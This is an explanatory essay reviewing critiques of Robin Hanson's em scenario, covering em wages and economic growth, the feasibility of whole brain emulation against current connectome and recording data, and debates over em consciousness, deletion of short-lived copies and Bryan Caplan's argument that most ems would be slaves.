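# Critiques of Robin Hanson's em scenario: feasibility, welfare and value loss

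## What does Hanson forecast, and how much does he claim for it?

Robin Hanson's em scenario forecasts a society in which software copies of human brains do almost all the work and earn little more than it costs to run them. An "em" is a working emulation of a particular person's brain, which a computer can copy, pause, and run faster or slower. Ems would be made by whole brain emulation, which reproduces a brain's function in a computer by copying its structure and internal dynamics in enough detail. Hanson is an economist at George Mason University who earlier worked as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) sketched the idea in an essay, and *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) developed it into a book, covering subjects from cooling pipes to swear words.

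### From one scan to a world of copies

Hanson compares emulating a brain to moving an old program to a new machine. An engineer can write an emulator that makes the new computer behave like the old one, and the program then runs even if no one knows how it works. Doing this for a brain requires cheap computers, scans with enough spatial and chemical detail, and a model of how each type of brain cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones. In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, an interview with the science journalist John Horgan, Hanson guessed that all three would probably be good enough within roughly a century.

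The first scans destroy the brain, and the people scanned are at the peak of their careers. Once a scan exists, copying it is cheap. An employer who wants a million good lawyers trains one em and copies it a million times, and has little reason to copy the second-best candidate. Hanson told Horgan that most ems would therefore descend from a few hundred very productive humans. In the book, most wages go to the thousand most productive "clans", each made up of all the copies of one person. Ems trust their clans more than people now trust their families, and clans handle much of their members' finance, legal liability and wage bargaining.

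Running an em twice as fast takes about twice as much hardware, and Hanson thinks this holds from a millionth of human speed to about a million times human speed. He expects the typical working em to run a thousand times faster than a human. Training is wasted if the job changes before the career ends, so an em wants to fit its working life inside one doubling of the economy. If the economy doubles every month, an em at that speed experiences about 83 subjective years per doubling.

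Much of the work is done by "spurs", short-lived copies that each do one task and then end or retire. Hanson illustrated the saving in io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*. An em who works eight hours and rests for sixteen uses 24 hours of hardware for eight hours of work. A copy that stops after working eight hours uses only eight hours of hardware, at a third of the cost.

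In Hanson's scenario, biological humans cannot compete with ems, so they live off assets such as land, shares and patents, which grow in value about as fast as the economy. The em era lasts a year or two by the calendar, though a fast em experiences it as thousands of years. Hanson does not try to describe what follows.

### Why wages fall to the price of hardware

Skilled workers are well paid today partly because it takes decades to raise and train more of them. When factories can make workers, labour supply becomes as elastic as hardware supply: if pay rises a little above cost, somebody builds more hardware and fills it with copies. Hanson told io9 that the wage for each kind of job would fall to the sum of three costs, which one can write as

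wage ≈ *h* + *T*/*n* + *p*

where *h* is the cost of renting and running the hardware for one em, *T* is the cost of training an em for the job, *n* is the number of trained copies who share that cost, and *p* is whatever extra it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the work. With millions of copies *T*/*n* almost vanishes. What is left is close to a subsistence wage, which for an em means pay that just covers its hardware, energy and upkeep. Economists call this a Malthusian condition, after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that wages fall to near subsistence when population can grow faster than output.

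It is less clear how close wages would come to subsistence. Hanson estimates in the book that almost all wages fall to within a factor of four of hardware and utility costs once the market has a thousand scanned humans and a thousand useful "mind tweaks" (small changes to an em's mental settings, similar in effect to a drug). The investor Peter McCluskey, in Bayesian Investor's *Book review*, wanted to know whether ems earn 50% above subsistence or 1%, since the difference matters a lot to the em. A reply under the review, apparently by Hanson, guessed that 10% was typical.

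In 1994 Hanson imagined an uploaded contract lawyer who agrees to be copied whenever she thinks the copy would find life worth living on its expected wage. Lawyers who reason this way keep copying until pay falls to the lowest level they will accept. A handful of them can lower pay for the whole profession and push out everyone who wanted more, even if most ems dislike the terms.

Hanson reports in *Age of Em Criticism* that two early reviewers doubted wages would fall so far. The economist Peter St Onge pointed out that an em costs very little to run compared with a human, and he could not see the value of human-like labour dropping to that level however many workers there were. Neerav Kingsland, an education reformer, suggested that copying oneself might become taboo, as teenage pregnancy is. Hanson replied to both that, for most of the time before industry, an extra worker's productivity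 was very low despite taboos against having children.

This works better against Kingsland than against St Onge. A taboo has to bind nearly everyone, because a few clans that ignore it can fill the jobs. Hanson grants that strong global regulation of copying could keep wages up, but thinks it would need surveillance that is hard to manage. St Onge's point is that farm labour earned little because land was scarce, and each extra worker on the same field added less. Hanson himself wrote in *Brain emulation economies* (Angle Journal, 2015) that ems would have enormous room to grow before land and raw materials mattered much, so the farming analogy lacks the scarcity that kept farm wages low.

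The supply argument itself contains a better answer to St Onge. As long as an em earns more than its hardware costs to rent, anyone with capital can profit by adding another em, so investors keep adding them until wages fall or hardware rents rise enough to close the gap. This requires open competition, and in a passage of the book that his colleague Bryan Caplan quotes on Econlib, Hanson explicitly assumes that enough ems are willing to copy themselves and that they have not organised to avoid competing. With a thousand clans earning most of the world's wages, a cartel doesn't seem far-fetched, and the 1994 essay mentioned copy families that limit their own numbers to control prices.

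### A conditional forecast, and the odds on it

Most of the book argues that if cheap ems arrive before other machines can do most human jobs, and if markets stay competitive and lightly regulated, then society will look roughly as Hanson describes. Whether ems will arrive, and arrive first, is a separate question, as is whether the result would be good. Someone can accept the wage argument and still think that ems are impossible, or that their world would be a horror.

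Hanson's forecasts are mostly conditional. He says he asks what is likely if nobody makes a special effort to prevent it, before asking what anyone should want. He told Horgan that the scenario may not happen, but that if the future deserves a hundred books on different scenarios, any scenario with at least a one percent chance deserves one. Caplan accuses Hanson of presenting the em era favourably and then, when challenged, protesting that he is only describing it.

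The book also gives odds, which the psychiatrist Scott Alexander quotes in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*. Hanson expects his analysis to usefully inform at least 30% of future situations given his key assumptions, and at least 10% without them. Hanson later quoted the same passage in *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, but with 5% as the second figure; the revised paperback of 2018 may explain the difference. In that post he raised the second figure to 80%, because he had come to think that ems would still find plenty of jobs whenever they arrived. Unless the analysis is more useful when its assumptions fail, the chance given the assumptions must be at least as high as the overall chance, so he must have become more confident about both.

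These numbers are hard to score. "Usefully informed" is a low standard, and nobody has said how to tell when a future meets it. The book puts the odds of a completely accurate forecast below one in a thousand, as Andy Fitch noted when interviewing Hanson in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*. Alexander complained that Hanson states modest odds but forecasts in great detail.

### Would the economy double every month?

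The world economy now doubles about every fifteen years. Hanson considers doubling times of a month, a week, a day or less for the em era, and uses one month as his working figure. An economy that doubles monthly is 4,096 times larger after a year.

The theory behind this is fairly ordinary. Suppose output is *Y* = *A K*^*a* *L*^(1−*a*), where *K* is capital, *L* is labour, *A* is the level of technology and *a* is capital's share of income, about one third in rich countries. If labour stays fixed, doubling the machines raises output by only about 26%, which is why growth today depends on innovation. If factories can make workers too, both inputs can double, which doubles output, and the process can repeat without diminishing returns. Economists call this an AK model. Hanson argues in *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, on Overcoming Bias, that such a model makes monthly doubling plausible.

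Hanson bases the one-month doubling time on today's factories, not on the model alone. In the model, the growth rate depends on how fast the economy can reproduce its own equipment. He reckons that machine shops and factories take one to three months to make machines equivalent to the ones they contain. He also cites a 3D printer that can print about half of its own components in three days. The printer could copy itself in about a week if the other half took equally long, or in about five weeks if it took ten times longer.

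That condition is hard to meet because a machine shop that copies its own machines still buys steel, electricity and chips from suppliers, who would have to double their output on the same schedule. An em economy depends above all on computer hardware, and a chip factory takes years to build today. Even the designs for nearly self-replicating systems that Hanson cites would have needed six to twelve months to copy themselves.

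He also extrapolates from earlier jumps in growth. In his 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, he put the doubling time at about a quarter of a million years for foragers, 900 years for farmers and 15 years for industry. Growth sped up about 250-fold at the first change and 60-fold at the second. He wrote that another jump of that size would bring the doubling time down to between a week and a month. Dividing 15 years by those factors gives about three weeks to three months, which still includes his working figure. A bigger worry is that the trend rests on two well-attested transitions. Hanson adds earlier ones, such as the growth of animal brains, but calls them very speculative, and in the book he concedes that the whole method gives only a weak clue.

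Caplan calls monthly doubling the book's "single craziest claim". In *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, published on Bet On It, he lists obstacles: zoning, regulation even in the friendliest countries, natural resources, location, and any crucial task that ems do badly, which humans would have to do at human speed. The last seems the most serious, because Hanson's 2008 article describes most economic tasks as complements, each worth more when the others go well, and in such an economy one slow task can hold up the rest.

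Caplan also argues that because almost all fantastic claims are false, Hanson's forecast should have a prior probability near zero, and that a 3D printer and a short historical series can't raise it much. Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em* that the same reasoning could have ruled out the jumps to farming and industry. Obstacles probably did delay those eras, he said, but people eventually overcame them. He argued that people have a strong incentive to overcome such obstacles, since the first city or nation to do so might quickly come to dominate the world. He added that his book is mainly about what happens afterwards.

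In a Bet On It rejoinder titled *The Age of Em*, like the book, Caplan said that for the economy to double monthly, it would have to overcome an accelerating series of bottlenecks, since bigger and faster changes run into more of them. He gave ems a 1% chance of arriving within a century. If they did arrive, he considered one in a million a generous estimate of the chance of monthly doubling. He also predicted that at least 95% of empirical growth economists would side with him.

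Neither Hanson nor Caplan really settles how fast the economy could grow. Hanson's reply shows that growth can jump, but the earlier jumps took centuries or millennia to complete, and "eventually" does little to support a forecast measured in months. If the book starts only after the obstacles are gone, it also assumes their removal. Caplan names kinds of bottleneck but doesn't say how fast any of them would let the economy grow. When he wrote on Econlib (2016) that the economy would never double even annually, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky asked in the comments which bottleneck no amount of technology could double in a year. The post records no answer. Caplan's 95% figure is a guess about a survey he did not run, and a one-in-a-million prior would probably have ruled out the Industrial Revolution too.

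Hanson's earlier paper *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* presents a formal model in which machines at first raise human wages and later replace human workers. With conservative parameters, growth in the model rises from 4.3% a year to about 40%, a doubling time of about two years. That would be unprecedented, but much slower than doubling every month.

The assumed doubling time affects how long the scenario takes much more than whether wages are low. Low wages require only that the supply of ems can grow faster than demand, which a two-year doubling time could plausibly allow. In Overcoming Bias' *Researcher Returns Diminish*, Hanson treats ten doublings as a whole era of em history. That era would last ten months with monthly doublings but twenty years with a doubling every two years, which would give governments and biological humans far longer to react.

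Even if Hanson is right about both wages and growth, critics still have three objections. The first concerns feasibility, since brain emulation may be much harder than its 2008 technical roadmap suggested, or other AI may take the jobs first. The second concerns welfare, because ems might be slaves and biological humans might lose their property or their lives. The third is loss of value. Competition might remove whatever makes em lives worth having, an outcome the philosopher Nick Bostrom described as a "Disneyland with no children".

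## Can a human brain be emulated, and would that happen before other AI?

The standard plan for building an em is the technical report *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008). In it, the computational neuroscientist Anders Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote up a two-day workshop held in Oxford in 2007. Hanson attended, and Sandberg and Bostrom cite him for the idea that copyable brains could have an immense economic impact. The workshop deliberately left out economics, ethics and the philosophy of mind, so the report covers only how someone might build an em and what could go wrong.

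### The 2008 roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an emulation from a simulation. Treat a brain as a state *x* that changes from moment to moment by a rule *f*, given inputs *I*, and produces outputs *O* by a rule *g*:

*x*(*t*+1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)), *O*(*t*) = *g*(*x*(*t*))

A simulation only has to produce the same outputs, while an emulation also has to use the same *f*, so that it behaves like the original for the same reasons. The match needn't be exact, because brains are noisy and probably chaotic. An em succeeds if it does what the person might have done under slightly different noise.

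Emulating a brain has three steps. A lab preserves the brain chemically, slices it, and images the slices at a resolution of about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. Software then traces the neurons through the images, finds the synapses (the junctions where one neuron signals to another), and estimates how each part responds. Finally, a computer runs the resulting model with a simulated body and surroundings.

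Nobody has to understand how the whole brain produces thought, only how each type of cell processes signals, as Hanson told Horgan.

Whole brain emulation requires what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which means there is a level of detail below which the specifics stop mattering. The currents in a computer chip fluctuate constantly, but a program depends only on whether each bit is a 0 or a 1, so an emulator can copy the bits and ignore the electronics. Turbulent water has no such level, because what happens at the smallest scale keeps changing what happens at the largest. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that the brain has one somewhere between atoms and whole brain regions, and they accept that emulation is infeasible if it doesn't.

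"Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap" lists eleven levels of detail at which a brain might be emulated, from broad mental functions down to quantum physics. In an informal poll at the workshop, most people guessed that a level from 4 to 6 would be enough. Two thought less detail would do, and two thought that early ems might need level 8 or 9, which include the states of protein complexes.

| Level | What the model tracks | Memory (terabytes) | Operations per second | Earliest year on $1 million of hardware |
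|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Each neuron's firing and the state of its synapses | 8,000 | 10^18 | 2019 to 2042 |
| 5 | Also ion channels, voltages and currents within each neuron | 10,000 | 10^22 | 2033 to 2068 |
| 6 | Also concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 1,000,000 | 10^25 | 2044 to 2087 |

The earlier year in each range comes from the price trend for supercomputers and the later one from the trend for ordinary computers. Spending $1 billion instead of $1 million brings the earlier date forward by about 11 years and the later one by about 19. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if level 5 is enough, human emulations should be possible before mid-century.

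That result is weaker than Hanson needs. On the slower trend, a level 5 em runs before 2050 only if somebody spends a billion dollars on its computer, and an em that expensive won't push down anyone's wages. The dates also cover only computing, not when anyone will be able to scan a human brain or know what to do with the scan.

### What researchers can now map and record

Sandberg and Bostrom expected computing power and money for scanning facilities to limit the field. Seventeen years later, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues) identified a lack of data as a more basic problem, describing brain models as "severely data-constrained".

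Two kinds of data matter: the connectome, which is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them, and recordings of what living neurons do.

| Animal | Neurons | Connectome | Largest recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | About ten complete maps | About half the neurons |
| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, checking under way | About 80% of the brain |
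| Adult fruit fly | About 140,000 | Complete for a female brain and for a male brain and nerve cord | Tens of thousands of neurons |
| Mouse | Up to 100 million | One cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain | About a million neurons |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, under a millionth of the brain | Tiny areas, in patients |

Mapping brains has quickly become cheaper. The first worm connectome took 15 years and cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron, while recent zebrafish projects cost about $100 per neuron, largely because AI now does most of the tracing. At $100 per neuron, mapping a mouse brain would cost up to $10 billion and a human brain about $8.6 trillion. These estimates may be too low, since mammalian neurons are bigger and harder to trace. People had fully checked only 104 of the roughly 16,000 neurons in the human sample. But the price per neuron has already fallen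 more than a hundredfold, and after another fall of that size, a large government programme could afford to map a human brain.

Recording neural activity is harder. No one has yet recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal at once, even in a worm with 300 of them. The usual method films a protein that glows when a neuron is active. It typically takes between one and thirty pictures a second, which is too slow to catch individual signals in many neurons, and sessions last minutes or hours. A living brain can't be kept under a microscope for years, as dead tissue can. Zanichelli and colleagues expect whole-brain recording in mammals to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future.

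Memory is also a problem. A level 4 human model needs 8,000 terabytes, and the largest AI chip that Zanichelli and colleagues mention holds 288 gigabytes. One em would therefore fill about 28,000 chips. To meet the roadmap's million-dollar budget, each chip could cost no more than about $36.

### Why a wiring diagram is not enough

A complete map of a brain's connections isn't enough to predict what the brain will do, because circuits with the same wiring diagram can behave differently. Suppose two neurons are each connected to the other. If both connections are inhibitory, the neuron that starts out more active can silence the other and stay on. If both are excitatory, the two can keep each other active. If one excites and the other inhibits, activity may rise and fall in a cycle.

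Real neurons differ in many more ways, including how strong each synapse is, how quickly the cell responds, and how its connections change with experience. Electron microscopes, which produced nearly all existing connectomes, show the shape of a synapse but very little about its chemistry. Recordings of neural activity can fill some of the gaps, but many different combinations of these properties can produce the same activity. To tell them apart, researchers have to switch particular neurons on or off and see what changes.

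Scientists have had the worm's connectome since 1986 and still can't emulate the worm. In one experiment that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, researchers activated neurons in the worm's head and measured how signals travelled between 23,433 pairs of them. The signals often didn't follow the paths expected from the anatomy, because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they have no synapse with. No worm model yet includes neuropeptides, an important class of these chemicals.

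BAAIWorm, the most complete worm model, appeared in 2024 and covers 136 neurons. It reproduces the zigzag crawl of a worm following a chemical trail. Its builders could check only five of the neuron models against electrical measurements, and they inferred the rest from neurons with similar functions. So even for a worm, nobody has the full account of each cell type that Hanson told Horgan would be enough.

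Another group trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, without modeling the biology. The networks predicted brain activity for up to about 20 seconds. The group's scaling trend implies that reaching two minutes would require recordings from about 8,400 worms.

Results from fruit flies are more encouraging. Whole-brain models based on the fly connectome have correctly predicted how neurons respond during feeding and grooming, so wiring carries a lot of information, at least about fairly fixed behaviours. But Hanson's ems have to learn a profession and then practise it for decades of subjective time. Emulating that requires correct rules for how synapses change over hours and years, which are much harder to observe than a grooming reflex.

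Zanichelli and colleagues propose measuring wiring, activity and chemistry in the same individual worms, fish and flies to learn the rules by which structure determines function. Researchers could then apply those rules to mammals whose brains they can map but not fully record. The plan is sensible, but it assumes that the same rules hold in mammals, and many worm neurons don't fire the sharp electrical spikes that human neurons use.

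### Does an evolved brain have a clean level to copy?

The physicist Richard Jones thinks brain emulation rests on a false analogy with computers. As Hanson quotes him, Jones argues that because brains evolved and weren't designed, we can't expect them to have a "digital abstraction layer". Engineers build this layer into chips so that programs don't depend on the details of the physics underneath. Evolution was under no pressure to separate the two, and brains rely on whatever works, including individual molecules. Jones concludes that an emulation would need a molecularly accurate model of how the brain develops and rewires itself.

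Hanson replied that he would rather trust the experts in each field than Jones's "generic skepticism". He also said that brain scientists do see familiar design principles in brains, even though brains evolved.

I don't think this answers Jones, because a system can follow recognisable principles and still lack a level that someone can copy in isolation.

Knowing that the heart is a pump doesn't establish how much of its chemistry a working model must include. Jones denies that there is any convenient level at which the brain can be modeled without the finer details below it, and Hanson's reply doesn't show that there is one.

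Sandberg and Bostrom argue that brains keep working despite a great deal of internal noise, so a model whose errors are smaller than that noise should be good enough. An em therefore probably wouldn't have to track every molecule. By their estimate, doing so would take 10^43 operations per second and might not be affordable until the next century.

Jones has a stronger argument about plasticity, the way connections change with experience. Drugs that act on a single type of receptor can alter mood or stop people forming memories, so fairly small chemical errors in an emulation could produce a different person, or one who can't learn the job. This suggests that emulation would need level 6 or 7 (which adds proteins and gene activity) rather than level 4. Ems would then arrive later and be more expensive, but the objection doesn't show that they are impossible.

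Sandberg liked the book, but complained that Hanson put "too little effort" into making the basic idea of emulation plausible. His complaint carries weight because he co-wrote the roadmap and wants the idea to be considered fairly. A conditional forecast can assume its premise, but Hanson also gives odds that the scenario will happen, and those odds depend on whether emulation is possible.

### Ems or other AI first?

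In his book, Hanson estimates that ems are "roughly a century or so" away and that other human-level AI is much further off. For the second estimate, he informally asked experienced AI researchers how far their own subfield had come in the past twenty years. They typically said 5 to 10% of the way to human ability. At a constant rate, the full distance would take two to four centuries.

In his Slate Star Codex review, Scott Alexander accused Hanson of a double standard. Hanson set aside surveys of hundreds of AI researchers, which generally predicted human-level AI in less than fifty years, in favour of his own conversations. For ems, as far as Alexander could tell, Hanson consulted no neuroscientists and relied on a few hopeful futurists. Alexander also doubted that progress would stay constant as research budgets grew. The study Hanson cited to show that extra funding buys little extra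 progress was about government spending on crop research.

Alexander also argued that engineers rarely copy biology first. Cars don't have artificial muscles, the Wright brothers' plane didn't flap its wings, and power stations don't burn fuel the way cells do. The examples are good, but in each case engineers understood enough physics to find another route. Hanson could fairly reply that nobody understood intelligence that well, which is why copying a brain looked attractive.

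Machine learning has removed much of that advantage. The developers of a large language model don't need a theory of intelligence either, because training produces the model's internal workings. They also have more suitable data, since text is plentiful and easy to get, while emulation needs measurements that no instrument can yet make in a mammal. By late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, by Zanichelli and colleagues' estimate, and they haven't finished emulating the worm.

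However, training a language model is not a cheaper way to make an em. Zanichelli and colleagues imagine training one on somebody's diary. It could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably invent one. An em would have the memory or know that it didn't. This makes little difference to most employers, who want the work done.

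Unless AI progress stalls, ems will probably come too late to shape the early stages of the transition to powerful AI. Better AI would speed up tracing neurons and designing experiments, but labs would still have to preserve, slice and image the tissue. Scanning also destroys the brain, so a team that forgot to measure an important molecule couldn't measure it later. And researchers would want to succeed with mice before trying a person.

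### What Hanson says now

Hanson has changed his mind less than one might expect. His 2023 talk *What if Cheap Emulations?* still suggested that the em era could begin in the next century, with a transition of less than a decade. On the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he compared ems with language models and discussed reaching full human-level AI in the next 60 to 90 years. If he accepts that range, other AI is likely to come first by his own numbers. The conversation also covered why chess and routine benchmarks are poor guides to how AI will perform in the economy, which helps explain why impressive demonstrations haven't changed his view more.

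In 2026 Hanson was still presenting the scenario, in a talk named after the book at a Foresight Institute event in Puerto Rico. His clearest recent statement is in Info-Tech's *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity*, an interview from about ten years after the book. He said ems are "not obviously" the first kind of AI we will get, but still have a substantial chance of being the first to reach human level. He also said he now fears, and perhaps expects, a longer delay than he had hoped.

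Hanson expects the delay because he thinks civilisation will decline before it recovers and builds ems, not because of language models. In his view, the world has merged into a few large cultures, which has weakened the competition that used to weed out bad customs. A long decline would set back other AI too, so ems could still come first. But it would have to begin before AI reaches human level, and "substantial" looks too generous given how fast AI is improving.

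### What survives if other AI comes first

If other AI comes first, Hanson's arguments about wages and growth hold up best, because they depend on workers being cheap to copy rather than human. But his prediction of low wages for ems would then be about the price of AI labour, and there may be no one who has to live on that wage.

An em labour market survives only if ems do some jobs better or more cheaply than AI. Hanson thinks they would. In his view, human minds have been losing jobs to machines partly because they run on biological hardware, a handicap that emulation would remove. But ems would also compete with AI for the same chips. At today's memory sizes, one em would need 28,000 chips, so an employer would have to prefer that em to whatever AI could do with them.

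The book's social detail is the part least likely to apply if other AI arrives first. Copying, variable speed and short-lived spurs could apply to any software worker. Retirement, romance, the need for rest and holidays, and clans of people who share a childhood all come from the human brain, and there is no obvious reason for them to appear in an AI economy. People might still have themselves emulated to avoid death, which Sandberg and Bostrom list among the motives for the technology. Those ems would need savings or a patron, because they couldn't count on finding work.

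## Would ems and biological humans live well?

Hanson says he sets aside the philosophy of mind and asks only what kind of society ems would form. Caplan doesn't believe him, and points out in his list of criticisms on Bet On It that Hanson calls ems our "descendants" and writes very little about the biological humans alive at the same time, as if ems were plainly people. Hanson replied that this was a complaint about language and emphasis. He added that a book that kept replacing "people" with "machines that act like humans" would be unreadable, and that very little happens to biological humans in the em era anyway. Caplan called that last claim bizarre, since on Hanson's own account those humans become fabulously rich and stop working almost overnight.

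For most of the book, Hanson can stay neutral on whether ems have experiences, because an em that behaves like a good lawyer fills the same job at the same wage either way. But he also evaluates the em world. In the chapter summaries on the book's website, he writes that it does well by the utilitarian test of how many creatures find their lives worth living. An em without experiences can't find its life worth living, so it wouldn't count toward that number.

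### Can an em feel anything?

*Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski, 2022) quotes Tyler Bancroft's argument that emulations might be conscious. Bancroft reasons that consciousness is a product of the brain, brain cells obey physical laws, and a computer can solve the equations that describe them to any precision, so we have to consider that a simulated brain might be conscious. The conclusion is cautious because a computer might reproduce what brain cells do without reproducing everything they give rise to. A familiar thought experiment weakens this doubt. Suppose surgeons replaced someone's neurons one at a time with devices that send the same signals. The person would go on talking normally, and it is hard to say at which neuron their conscious experience would stop.

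On the other side, Chomanski cites Eric Mandelbaum, who suggested in 2022 that consciousness may depend on how neurons pass information between electrical and chemical forms. A conscious emulation might then have to copy processes inside each neuron, in much finer detail than most supporters expect. But the makers of ems would stop adding detail once the em did its job well. If Mandelbaum is right, such an em could be an excellent worker and feel nothing, while sincerely reporting that it had feelings.

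Hanson dismissed such doubts in a 2016 comment on Econlib, telling Caplan that he seemed to value only creatures made of atoms with eight protons (oxygen). That reply works against someone who simply prefers flesh, but it doesn't address Mandelbaum's worry, which is about what neurons do rather than what they are made of.

While the question is open, Anders Sandberg recommends caution. In *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), he proposed judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with real ones. BioEdge quotes him as saying that researchers should assume an emulation "could have the same mental properties as the original system". On that assumption, pinching an emulated mouse's tail would be as cruel as pinching a real mouse's tail, an example that Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* takes from his paper. He suggested safeguards such as virtual painkillers and leaving out the brain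 systems that produce pain.

The worst suffering might come before any em is fit to work. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine an emulation called Emma, built from an average of thousands of scanned brains. She needs the equivalent of several million years of processing before her mind is as coherent as a dream or a psychosis, and about another million before she thinks clearly. Her makers then erase her memory and adjust her mind whenever she makes a choice they dislike. Bradley and Saad don't present Emma as a prediction, but they argue that treating her this way would be gravely wrong and that developers should wait until they know how to avoid it.

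An em copied from one person's scan might start out closer to sane. But its makers would still have to run faulty versions to find out what was wrong with them, and Hanson's scenario begins only after they have finished that work.

### Could a poor em live well?

Hanson argues that poverty would hurt ems much less than it has hurt humans. An em on a subsistence wage need not suffer hunger, exhaustion, pain, sickness, grime or sudden unexpected death. Beautiful virtual surroundings would cost little, most jobs would be at least modestly challenging, and being poor would carry less stigma because nearly everyone would be poor.

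Retirement is cheap too, because an em that slows from the usual thousand times human speed to human speed cuts its running costs by 99.9%. If its savings doubled every month along with the economy, and hardware prices held steady, it could retire indefinitely on the returns once it had saved the cost of running at working speed for about 44 subjective days. An em paid 10% above subsistence could save that much in about 440 subjective days. If savings doubled every two years instead, it would need about 29 subjective years, still well within an em's career.

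The drawback of running slowly is that an em experiences less time per calendar year. If the em era lasts a year or two, a retiree running at human speed experiences only that much time. Hanson grants that the instability of em civilisation limits how long slow retirees can expect to live.

Bostrom thinks we can infer little about how an em would feel from its good surroundings. In a passage of *Superintelligence* (2014), which the blog Qualia Computing reprinted as *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (2017), he argues that an em's owners could adjust its mood directly and would choose whichever mood earned them the most. An em's happiness would therefore depend on whether happy workers are the most productive. Most people today call themselves at least quite happy, and the average rating is 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4. But cheerfulness may have evolved partly to impress other people,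 and an anxious fixation on avoiding mistakes might suit most employers better.

Bostrom imagines a worker on a steep treadmill whose next break, which will also be its death, is 49 years away. He says only that we can't rule this out. He also thinks em life could be close to paradise if the most productive mood turned out to be joyful eagerness. Hanson's evidence for the happier outcome is that productive people tend to be happier. But nobody set those people's moods, and some may be happy because their work went well.

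Selection also makes consent less reassuring. *Superintelligence 18*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, summarises his worry that digital workers might live much like slaves and that employers might select them for liking it. A commenter there pointed out that some egoists would agree to copying with almost no assurances, because they wouldn't identify with the copy. In Hanson's 1994 example, a contract lawyer copies herself only if she expects the copy to find life worth living. An egoist who copied without that condition could undercut her.

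### Is ending a spur a death?

Most ems in Hanson's scenario are spurs, so deleting spurs is the most common event in the em world that a present-day reader might call a killing. In his 2017 TED talk, *What would happen if we upload our brains to computers?*, Hanson compares a spur to someone who takes a drug at the start of a party and won't remember the party the next day. Near the end of the evening, that person could think "I'm about to die", or that they will go on tomorrow without the memory. Hanson predicts that ems will take the second view "not because it's philosophically correct, but because it helps them get along."

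This is a forecast about attitudes, and it doesn't show that deletion is harmless. The comparison holds for memory, since in both cases the survivor remembers everything up to the start and nothing after. It fails for physical continuity, because the partygoer's brain wakes up the next morning, while the spur's process stops and a different one carries on. People who think survival consists in memory and character will see a spur's end as the loss of an hour or a day, while those who think it requires the same continuing process will see it as a death.

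The answer matters a lot in Hanson's example of an em plumber, who remembers twenty pleasant, leisurely years of working two hours a day. Each day, a thousand copies of the plumber did a two-hour job and only one lived on to the next day, so about 7.3 million copies ended over the twenty years.

The loss also grows with the length of the copy's life. Forgetting an hour is ordinary, but Hanson also describes teams that employers create together and later end or retire together, and a team member might lose years of friendships. Cost is a weak excuse for erasing these workers. Hanson estimates that ems can afford to save an archive copy of themselves every five subjective minutes, so an employer could usually store a finished worker instead of deleting it, although nobody may ever run the stored copy again.

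### Caplan's case that most ems would be slaves

Caplan thinks a large majority of ems would be "effectively slaves with little human personality". In a July 2016 post on Bet On It, Caplan gave the argument in five steps:

1. Most people won't feel that ems are human, so the law won't protect them.
2. The humans who make ems will choose whose brains to copy and what situation the copies wake up in. Without moral or legal limits, self-interest will guide them.
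3. A selfish owner's only reason not to treat workers as slaves is uncertainty about what they can do, especially if the owner can pick docile ones.
4. Copying removes the uncertainty. The owner runs a few dozen copies with their lives at stake, sees what they achieve, and demands as much from all the others under threat of pain.
5. Kindness gets more expensive as the em economy grows, and workers selected for docility won't rebel.

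The fourth step is the most original. Harsh quotas waste labour with ordinary slaves, whose abilities differ, because an owner who threatens to kill every slave below the 90th percentile of output has to kill 90% of them. With identical copies, the owner can set the quota at the output that mind is known to achieve.

In *Robin's Turing Test*, published on Bet On It, Caplan expects people to treat ems worse than animals and more like videogame characters. He also thinks ems wouldn't be conscious, so he considers a world of em slaves and rich humans a great outcome. His prediction is alarming only to people who disagree with him about em consciousness.

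Hanson's first reply, in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status*, is that early scans destroy the brain, so either the first people scanned expect decent treatment or somebody has to kill them against their will. This gives volunteers bargaining power before the scan but not after it. In Overcoming Bias' *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson concedes that attitudes could change, and that copies of a single productive em could fill a whole slave sector if the law allowed it. That em would not have to be willing, since a stolen copy would work as well.

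He also argues that coercion suits simple work. Slave owners used close control and pain for rowing galleys or picking cotton, but gave slaves in complex jobs more discretion and often some income. Caplan answered that research on motivation studies workers who are free to quit, and that Stalin's nuclear scientists built a bomb quickly while fearing execution. That example shows that frightened people can do difficult work, but not that fear made them better at it. American physicists had built a bomb four years earlier without that threat, and Soviet spies had passed on much of what the Americans learned.

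Hanson's historical argument is weaker. He wrote that slaves were usually a minority even where slavery was common, making up about 10% of the population in the Roman Empire and the American South. The economist Bradley Hansen corrected the Southern figure in *Robin Hanson on Slavery* (2016), writing that slaves made up at least 25% in Tennessee and as much as 57% in South Carolina. Hansen also disputed Hanson's claim that white men fathered only 1 to 2% of slave babies, since up to 10% of former slaves in some interviews reported a white father. He objected to treating indentured servitude as temporary slavery, and noted that the South had well-developed credit markets, which makes it doubtful that credit failures kept slaves from borrowing to buy their freedom.

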